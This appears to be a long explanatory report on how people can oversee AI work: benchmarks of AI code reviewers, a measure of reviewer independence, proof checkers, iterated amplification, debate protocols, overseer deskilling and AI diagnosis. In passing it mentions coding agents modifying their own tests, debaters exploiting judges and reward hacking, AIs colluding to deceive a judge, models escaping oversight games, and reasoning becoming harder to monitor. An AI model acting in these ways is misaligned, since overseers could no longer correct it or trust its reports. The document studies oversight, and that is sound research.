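A tool can check code better than a reviewer who understands it when the property being checked is easy to state. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, which checks whether an optimisation preserves what the code does. The policy calls the proof "a strong signal of value and correctness". The old code serves as the specification, so the reviewer can accept that the faster code is equivalent without following every step of the optimisation. The reviewer still needs to decide whether the speed is worth the extra complexity, which is the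 kind of judgement that group A made for group B.

Tools can also replace understanding where mistakes do little harm. Ghanem would let an agent's change go ahead without individual approval if the code is not security-sensitive and the change is easy to reverse, passes fixed tests, and passes review by a sufficiently different model. For code that controls logins or encryption, he wants a person to review the change before seeing the agent's reasons for it. In either case the agent must not control the checks because, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out, coding agents may modify their own tests.

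One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues would go much further, treating the code as a black box and having an AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed. This would depend on people being able to guarantee that the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. Naur might have partly agreed, since he preferred rewriting a dead program from scratch to reviving it. But the people who write the tests would then need to hold the theory of the program, and to think of cases such as the day before the birthday and people born on 29 February.

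Ghanem argues that the specification belongs to whoever the system is for, because they are entitled to decide what it should do, even though they may be wrong. An AI may know the law on leap-day birthdays better than the benefits office does, and a good one might raise the question unprompted, which the office should welcome. But when a claimant challenges the date, the office has to defend it, so someone there needs to know that there was a choice of dates and why the office chose this one.

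### How well AI reviewers find bugs

Many teams now use one AI to review another's code. To measure how well this works, Yang and colleagues searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They gave AI reviewers the 1,000 changes that had contained those bugs, without telling them that a bug existed. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most important comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

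The reviewer based on Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The second figure is strong evidence that AI review adds to human review, because the original review had missed all of those bugs. But the AI reviewer also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, so replacing them would have let some of those bugs through.

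The results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers also rarely ran the code, and some accepted misleading descriptions of a change, much as human developers trust an agent's plan. The benchmark does not count false alarms. Many of its changes also date from before coding agents existed, so it cannot show whether an AI is worse at finding the kinds of mistake that AIs make.

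False alarms can be a serious problem. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which eight models reviewed scientific code with planted defects. The most sensitive, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, but also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes, citing inadequate tests each time. Other models caught as few as 31 defects, and at least one rejected no sound changes. The project chose GPT-5.6 Sol anyway, which makes sense if a wrong scientific result does more harm than an unnecessary revision.

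AI reviewers are also weak at finding bugs when the code gives no hint of the rule it breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with short functions that each contained one bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the subject was and which model did the review. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five attempts, Claude raised a concern about how the data were sorted and then declared the calculation correct.

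### Measuring whether an AI reviewer is independent

The usual advice is to have a different company's model review the code. Ghanem considers this weak evidence of independence, because companies train their models on much of the same public code and sometimes build on the same base model. He proposes measuring independence directly, by comparing how many flaws get through with how many would get through if the two models' failures were unrelated:

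ρ = P(flawed and approved) / [P(flawed) × P(reviewer misses a planted flaw)]

The planted flaws must come from a source other than the builder. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the reviewer tends to miss the flaws this particular builder makes.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agent makes a mistake 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. On hard tasks, the figures are 18% and 50%. On average, the agent makes a mistake 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 30% of flaws planted evenly across the tasks. If mistakes and misses were independent, 3% of changes would be flawed and pass review. The actual rate is 0.2% on easy tasks and 9% on hard ones, or 4.6% overall, so the ratio of the actual rate to the independent one is about 1.5. The extra 1.6 percentage points are the covariance between the agent's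 chance of making a mistake and the reviewer's chance of missing it.

A high ratio does not prove that the agent and reviewer in this example share blind spots from their training, because both might do poorly on the same tasks only because those tasks are hard. To find out, a company could have two reviewers from different model families each examine the work of two agents, one from each family. If each reviewer does worse on code from its own family, shared training is the likely cause. If both do poorly on the same tasks regardless of which agent wrote the code, the tasks are probably just difficult.

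A ratio of 1 can also be misleading, because a reviewer that misses 90% of all flaws, whatever their source, would score 1. The ratio needs to appear beside the miss rate. An examiner can also count only flaws that someone has found. If the agent, the reviewer and the examiner all count 18 years as 6,570 days, which leaves out leap days, the mistake will not appear in any of the figures.

Ghanem has not measured the ratio, and he presents it as a hypothesis that related models fail together when they write, defend and test software. The evidence he cites supports the hypothesis for writing. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents produce 48 versions of Knight and Leveson's missile program, using 23 models. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three versions still cut the average number of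 failures from about 387 to 131. In a larger study, Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. Mixing models is therefore worthwhile, but a company that multiplies their error rates together will overestimate its safety.

The ratio can also be calculated for human reviewers. Ghanem predicts that it will be higher for people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own. An experiment could test this by having some reviewers record what they think the code does before they see the agent's description of the change.

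## Scalable oversight: checking work the overseer could not have done

A programmer who reviews an agent's code could usually have written it, given enough time. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to let people supervise AI on work that is too hard or too long for them to judge unaided. Overseers could not reproduce such work, so the researchers aim to meet the lenient reading of the criterion, which requires only that overseers be able to check it.

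Computer science offers some reason for optimism. In the large class of problems known as NP, every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check quickly, though there may be no quick way to find that proof. If the same were true of scientific advice or business plans, people could supervise systems far more capable than themselves. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman describes an ambitious version of this hope, in which every AI answer that people rely on ultimately rests on something a human fully understood.

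### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, points that are close enough together land in different places. The conjecture held that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, no two points land in the same place, however far apart.

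In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can check the three points by substitution. For example, the third coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is also routine.

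Finding the map was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that every non-constant coefficient of the determinant has to be zero, and a determinant of this kind could have 1,329 of them. The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of its three polynomials. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found a solution.

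The map is a certificate, because checking it requires no trust in Fable, Alpöge or Anthropic. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated the same day as the announcement.

Understanding the counterexample took longer. Tao's explanation, published a day later, starts from the fact that three points map to the same point because a product of three linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways. But Tao had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for a later step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear in the formulas but not their coefficients. An overseer doesn't need these explanations to decide whether the conjecture is false, but they would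 probably help someone who wants to know whether it also fails in two dimensions, where it remains open.

### What a proof checker settles

Proofs that something is impossible are often long, though a counterexample can be short. In November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-written proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The obvious method of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications, and the exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

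OpenAI published the first half of this result, that methods with an exponent of 9/4 exist, in October, and people soon reconstructed it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an independent proof by Rafael Pass and extensions by other mathematicians. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) is a guide to the argument. The second half, new in November, is that no method can do better, including methods nobody has thought of, so trying out algorithms could never establish it.

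OpenAI therefore also released a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a few standard axioms, regardless of the proof's length or author. The site Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through two separate checkers, which gives some protection against a bug in either. Ordinary manuscripts don't get this kind of machine check. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers that it had not formalised, after a sign error was found.

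A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement is the one people meant to prove. Maier read the statement for the 9/4 proof and found that it covers programs that add, subtract and multiply, whereas the manuscript's main theorem also allows division. This matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions does not change it over infinite number systems. But someone had to notice the difference and know Strassen's result. The manuscript also gives a minimum number of operations for each grid size, and the formal proof does not cover that exact figure.

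Formal proof therefore changes what the overseer has to reconstruct. A mathematician has to read a short file of definitions rather than follow 111 pages, and justify, independently of the AI, that the definitions capture the original question. This is especially important when the same model writes both the argument and its formal version, as it did for the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model that misunderstood the question could formalise the wrong statement and prove it correctly, just as a program can provably follow a faulty rule about leap years.

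A checker also does not show anyone what a proof means. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 9/4 proof also settled a 1970s question about how large a circuit must be to test whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed, but two outside mathematicians spotted it when they read the published proof.

### Splitting a question into parts a person can do

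Nobody can write a formal statement of "this contract is safe to sign" for a computer to check. Other proposals for scalable oversight are attempts to build something like a certificate from small judgements that a person can make.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei took this approach in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), which introduced a training method called iterated amplification. Suppose a manager needs to know whether a 600-page contract ever makes the company liable for a supplier's mistakes, but can read only a page or two at a time. The training might go like this:

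1. The manager takes a short passage, splits the question about it into smaller questions, and gives these to an AI that can already answer them.
2. The manager combines the AI's answers into an answer for the whole passage.
3. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly.
4. The manager uses the improved AI to answer parts of a question about a longer passage, and the cycle repeats until the AI can handle the whole contract.

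The manager can justify the way the parts fit together, but has to trust the AI's answers to most of the parts. This trust is reasonable only if the question splits into parts that can be answered separately. A clause on page 40 may look harmless until a definition on page 500 changes its meaning, and someone who asks about each half of the document separately could miss this. Small chances of error can also add up. If an answer depends on 1,000 parts, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

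In experiments on algorithmic tasks with known answers, models trained with amplification learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers, although amplification took about twice as much computation per question. It also needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split the tasks. The results show that amplification can work when there is a good way to split the task, but they don't show that there is one for contracts or business plans.

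### A debate over 1,024 steps

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the human judge has to decide only one small part of the problem. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and training rewards the winner, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows to a library the function uses, and then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

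Suppose, for example, that AI A states the result of a 1,024-step calculation and AI B says it is wrong. Each step applies a simple rule to the number from the step before. The judge can check any one step but doesn't have time to check them all.

Both AIs agree on the starting number. The judge asks A for the number after step 512. If B disputes it, A must have made a mistake somewhere in the first 512 steps. If B accepts it, the mistake must be in the second half, which begins with a number they agree on and ends with one they don't. Either way, this halves the number of steps in dispute. The table shows what happens if A's mistake is at step 389.

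| Round | A gives the number after step | B's response | Steps still in dispute | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Disputes | 1–512 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 | Accepts | 257–512 | 256 |
| 3 | 384 | Accepts | 385–512 | 128 |
| 4 | 448 | Disputes | 385–448 | 64 |
| 5 | 416 | Disputes | 385–416 | 32 |
| 6 | 400 | Disputes | 385–400 | 16 |
| 7 | 392 | Disputes | 385–392 | 8 |
| 8 | 388 | Accepts | 389–392 | 4 |
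| 9 | 390 | Disputes | 389–390 | 2 |
| 10 | 389 | Disputes | 389 | 1 |

The AIs agree that the number after step 388 was 417. Step 389 is to multiply by three, and A's answer is 1,261. The judge works out that it should be 1,251, so A loses. If A had made no mistakes, B's objections would have led to a step that the judge found correct, and B would have lost. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a calculation with a million steps needs about 20 rounds.

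The judge has reconstructed one step out of 1,024. This is enough to show that A's argument fails, but the judge still doesn't know the correct result and, contrary to Bowman's hope, doesn't understand the whole calculation. The judge assumes that B would have objected to any earlier mistake. Engels, Baek and colleagues warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) that advanced AIs might instead work together to deceive the judge.

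The method also depends on B knowing, in every round, whether the number A gives is right. In this example B can find out by running the calculation.

### Critiques and legible solutions

A simpler method is to have one AI criticise another's answer and let a person decide whether each criticism is valid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies by Saunders, McAleese and their colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

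With a critique, the person only has to work out whether the alleged flaw is real. If the critic finds nothing, the person has to trust that it missed nothing important. A critic that spots 90% of serious flaws is very useful, but reading its reports does not enable someone to find the other 10% if they could not have found them already.

Another approach is to train an AI to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could evaluate. The training was adversarial, so the verifier also had to evaluate solutions from a prover trained to get wrong ones accepted. A person can check each step of the resulting solutions, but the method assumes that what is easy for a small model to follow is also easy for people. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training aims at legible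 reasoning rather than true conclusions.

Overseers may also have less reasoning to read. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, including maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for earlier models.

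### When neither debater can find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater had no practical way to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this can split the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claim that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but could reliably tell which only if they could factor the number.

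If the dishonest debater keeps halving the range, the honest debater can only guess which half to challenge. Suppose the search covers every number up to the square root of RSA-2048, a range that contains exactly one of its prime factors. After ten rounds of guessing, the chance that this factor is still in the disputed range is 1 in 1,024, and the range still contains about 10³⁰⁵ numbers. B located A's mistake in the 1,024-step calculation by running the program, but here the test shows only that a mistake exists.

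The judge can't simply believe a debater who says, "There is a flaw, but I can't find it," because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step holds up on inspection. The judge could probably tell the difference in the factoring example, since proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones.

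In their recipe for such an argument, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough unchallenged falsehoods to support the answer.

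Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a debate only if the argument is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe iterated amplification has the same limitation. In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power could help an efficient judge decide any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. With realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the computing power to verify.

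This rules out a lot of useful knowledge. Long experience often justifies experts in being 90% confident of something, even if they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An AI that has learned from millions of examples may be in the same position.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way around the problem is to make the AI write out every step in a form that people can judge, so that no flaw can hide in an unexpanded part of the argument. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, this version can be too long for the AI to produce, even if its own reasoning was short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the argument short and no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw:

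1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

The prover's reward for correctly identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities grows with the size of the error. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true and exactly one is false, but neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while still saying that they cannot all be true. The prover then picks a claim, which will probably be true, and shows that the estimate was ten percentage points too low. If the prover does this again, the next error will be at most about one point, so obfuscation earns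 the prover very little.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average and needs computing power comparable to the prover's. But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is "stable". This means that if each claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

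Suppose two-thirds of 1,200 studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs 1,200 claims all to be true, a single error breaks it, so ρ is 1,200. The protocol therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence than for long chains of reasoning.

The 1,024-step calculation is such a chain. Splitting it into halves gives ρ = 2 at each of ten levels. With d levels, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Here that is only 1/2,048 of the largest reward available in the final round, and training would have to pick out this tiny signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim a saving over checking the full argument only for very stable arguments, so there would be no saving for this calculation.

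This partly answers Barnes and Christiano. It stops a dishonest prover from benefiting by hiding a flaw, but the protocol rejects delicate arguments whether they are true or false, so the judge still cannot recognise a correct one. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, though it leaves the overseer without an answer.

An earlier version of the protocol's proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 version of the paper.

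### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge had the text too, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge. More recent experiments test whether debate helps people judge claims outside their expertise.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

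Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy comparison, people questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Weighted voting by several judges did better than individual judgement, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate clearly helped these judges, but they were still wrong 42% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The comparison with consultancy also favors debate, because the consultant was sometimes assigned the false statement. Elasky and colleagues make this objection to earlier experiments of the same kind. An assistant that argues for the answer it considers best would probably do better than the consultant.

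Consultancy matters because most people who use AI at work consult a single model and decide whether to accept its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this person as the verifier in a mathematical proof system. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 25% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.1% of the time. But if all five checks miss the same errors, using all five may catch no more false claims than using one.

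### Experiments with AI judges

Developers also want to use weaker models as judges because people are too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model, the proposer, solved each problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

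The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with when the judge heard only the proposer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debaters' model (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
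| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (not significant) |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged solutions much better with a critic's help. This is good evidence that a judge can learn to check work it could not have produced. The critic could point to something specific for the judge to test, such as an input on which a program fails. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones.

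In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked solutions much less often when a critic was present, and summarised its opinion as if it were testimony. Human overseers make a similar mistake when they follow an AI's advice without opening the file. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding gives developers reason to test, before they rely on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at identifying right solutions and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

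Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so one critique may be enough when the judge can test the critic's objection directly.

AI judges fared less well in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models already answered most questions correctly, so a persuasive debater had more chances to mislead them than to correct them.

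Training with debate adds another risk, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit that judge. Another 2026 study, by Kenton and colleagues, found that debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) than standard training with AI feedback.

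### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the overseen system pulls further ahead of its overseer. They had language models play four games, including debate, in which a weaker "Guard" tries to stop a stronger "Houdini" from getting away with something. In debate, the judge is the Guard. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If Houdini's score in a game is E_H and the Guard's is E_G, the Guard's chance of winning is:

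1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard whose score in the game is 400 points below its opponent's should therefore win about one game in 11. But a model's skill at a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general ability. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating the two and used them to predict how well oversight would work when the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees is larger. They also allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and oversight must succeed at every step for the chain to succeed.

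With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the hidden villain in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting malicious behaviour hidden in code, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. Debate's rate is the highest mainly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the debate gives the judge almost no useful information.

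The trend within debate was more encouraging, because more capable models were better judges but, on most of the question sets, no more persuasive as debaters. If this continues, improving the judge could help oversight more than improving the debaters hurts it. The predictions assume that the fitted trends will hold, however. The models also played dishonestly only because the researchers instructed them to, and a model trained to deceive might improve at deception faster.

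## When overseers lose skill or systems surpass them

The gap in skill between overseers and an AI may widen because overseers get worse at a task once the AI does most of it, or because the AI becomes so good that their corrections usually make things worse. Engels and colleagues asked what happens when one model oversees a more capable one.

### Why overseers lose skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a system takes over more of the work, its operator practises less and knows less about what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

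The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may still recognise a badly worded clause, but a missing clause is harder to notice because the lawyer has to know what belongs in the contract, and lawyers learn that largely by drafting hundreds of them.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish skill from situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is currently happening. A good programmer who returns to a project after an agent has made 200 changes may have lost no skill but still not know how the program now works. The programmer has to study the program again, because practice on other projects won't supply that knowledge.

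Automation also changes which cases people see. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, warn that automating routine diagnoses leaves doctors with only the most difficult ones. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day, 48 of them easy, learns from the easy ones what normal anatomy looks like. If an AI takes over those 48, the radiologist gradually loses that knowledge but still has to judge the other two.

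It is less clear how much skill people lose. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions that researchers have documented declining proficiency among endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which software marks possible growths on the live video. The decline is worrying because it occurred even though these doctors still perform every procedure themselves.

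But such declines are hard to interpret. Suppose endoscopists find growths in 30% of unaided procedures before their hospital buys AI software, and in 25% of unaided procedures a year later. They may have lost skill. But if they now use the software mainly for high-risk patients, the remaining patients have fewer growths to find. If the hospital has become busier, they may be looking less carefully. Or they may have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that might disappear after a week without it. Showing doctors the same recorded procedures before and after the change would rule out differences between patients, and a comparison group that never used the software would help test the other explanations.

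Balepur and colleagues found that coding agents leave people with a weaker understanding of the code. This finding concerns what people learned about one program, so it doesn't show whether they became worse programmers. Mitchell and colleagues also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That suggests people do less mental work while the AI is helping, but it doesn't show that they would be worse at the task afterwards.

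Beginners may be at greater risk than experts. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills they would need to oversee it. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect this, because beginners have no earlier skill to lose. An organisation might see no decline among its experienced staff and discover only when they retire that nobody can replace them.

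Poor oversight could also make the AI worse, because developers often train and evaluate systems using people's approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired overseers approve anything fluent, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job even harder. They present this as a potential feedback loop, and nobody has yet shown how strong it is in practice.

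### Practice without the AI

The World Economic Forum article proposes almost the same test as the strict reading of independent reconstructability. It suggests that organisations ask "whether that human could still do the job without the AI", and whether they are actively maintaining that ability. Its model is aviation, where pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. It recommends that employers require similar practice of lawyers, programmers and other knowledge workers instead of relying on their good intentions.

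Manual flying helps pilots stay able to take over, but doesn't ensure that they notice when they need to. The same article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. They made errors about 55% of the time even when the information they needed was in front of them. Since these pilots were trained, lack of skill is probably not the main explanation.

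Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI and rotations between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output, so that they can still work unaided. Breaks, shifts and rotations don't depend on overseers noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues call for research to evaluate such measures, and it is still unclear how much practice is enough.

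Practising on live cases also causes extra wrong decisions, and more of them as the AI improves. The loan officer from the earlier example is wrong in 15% of cases and the AI in 5%, so if the officer decides 1,000 applications a year alone, about 100 more applicants will get a wrong decision. Old files would be better for practice because mistakes on them don't affect applicants, just as pilots can practise emergencies safely in a simulator. A judgement-first procedure also gives the officer daily practice, and the bank can still consider the AI's recommendation before it sends a letter.

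Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that these worries will fade as people get used to AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. People might adapt by learning when an AI is usually reliable. That is useful, but they could become very good at it and still lose the ability to handle cases where the AI is unreliable.

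### Microsoft's study of diagnosis

Even perfect practice cannot take overseers beyond the limits of human ability. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* that suggests how far AI may already exceed those limits in diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI starts with a short description of the patient and has to ask for everything else, such as symptoms, examination findings and test results. A separate language model acts as a gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The test measures whether the final diagnosis is right and how much the visits and tests would cost. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate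 a panel of physicians who propose possible diagnoses and choose the most informative tests.

MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

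These figures limit how many of the AI's correct diagnoses the doctors could have reproduced. Even if the AI was right whenever a doctor was, doctors with references could have reached at most 36 of every 83 of the AI's correct diagnoses on the hard cases, or 43%, and at most 59% on the emergency cases. Overseers like these would therefore fail the strict reading of the test on most of the hard cases, although the AI was usually right.

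Doctors might be better at checking a diagnosis than at reaching it themselves. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient from another study in *Science*. From the medical records, an AI model identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition, as the possible cause of the patient's heart inflammation. A doctor who had not thought of lupus could still look for it in the records and order tests to confirm it. Microsoft's scores compare the AI with doctors working separately, so they don't measure how often doctors would recognise whether a diagnosis suggested by the AI was right or wrong.

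The doctors' scores also depend on their tools. References alone raised their accuracy on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, and a hospital doctor can also ask a specialist. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. It also did not measure what happened to patients, since the cases were simulations. It now plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones.

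These are good reasons not to treat the 47-point gap as the difference AI would make in a hospital, but other studies point in the same direction. The study with the lupus patient, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, found that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on actual emergency department cases. Medical Economics cites another in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on a subset of 302.

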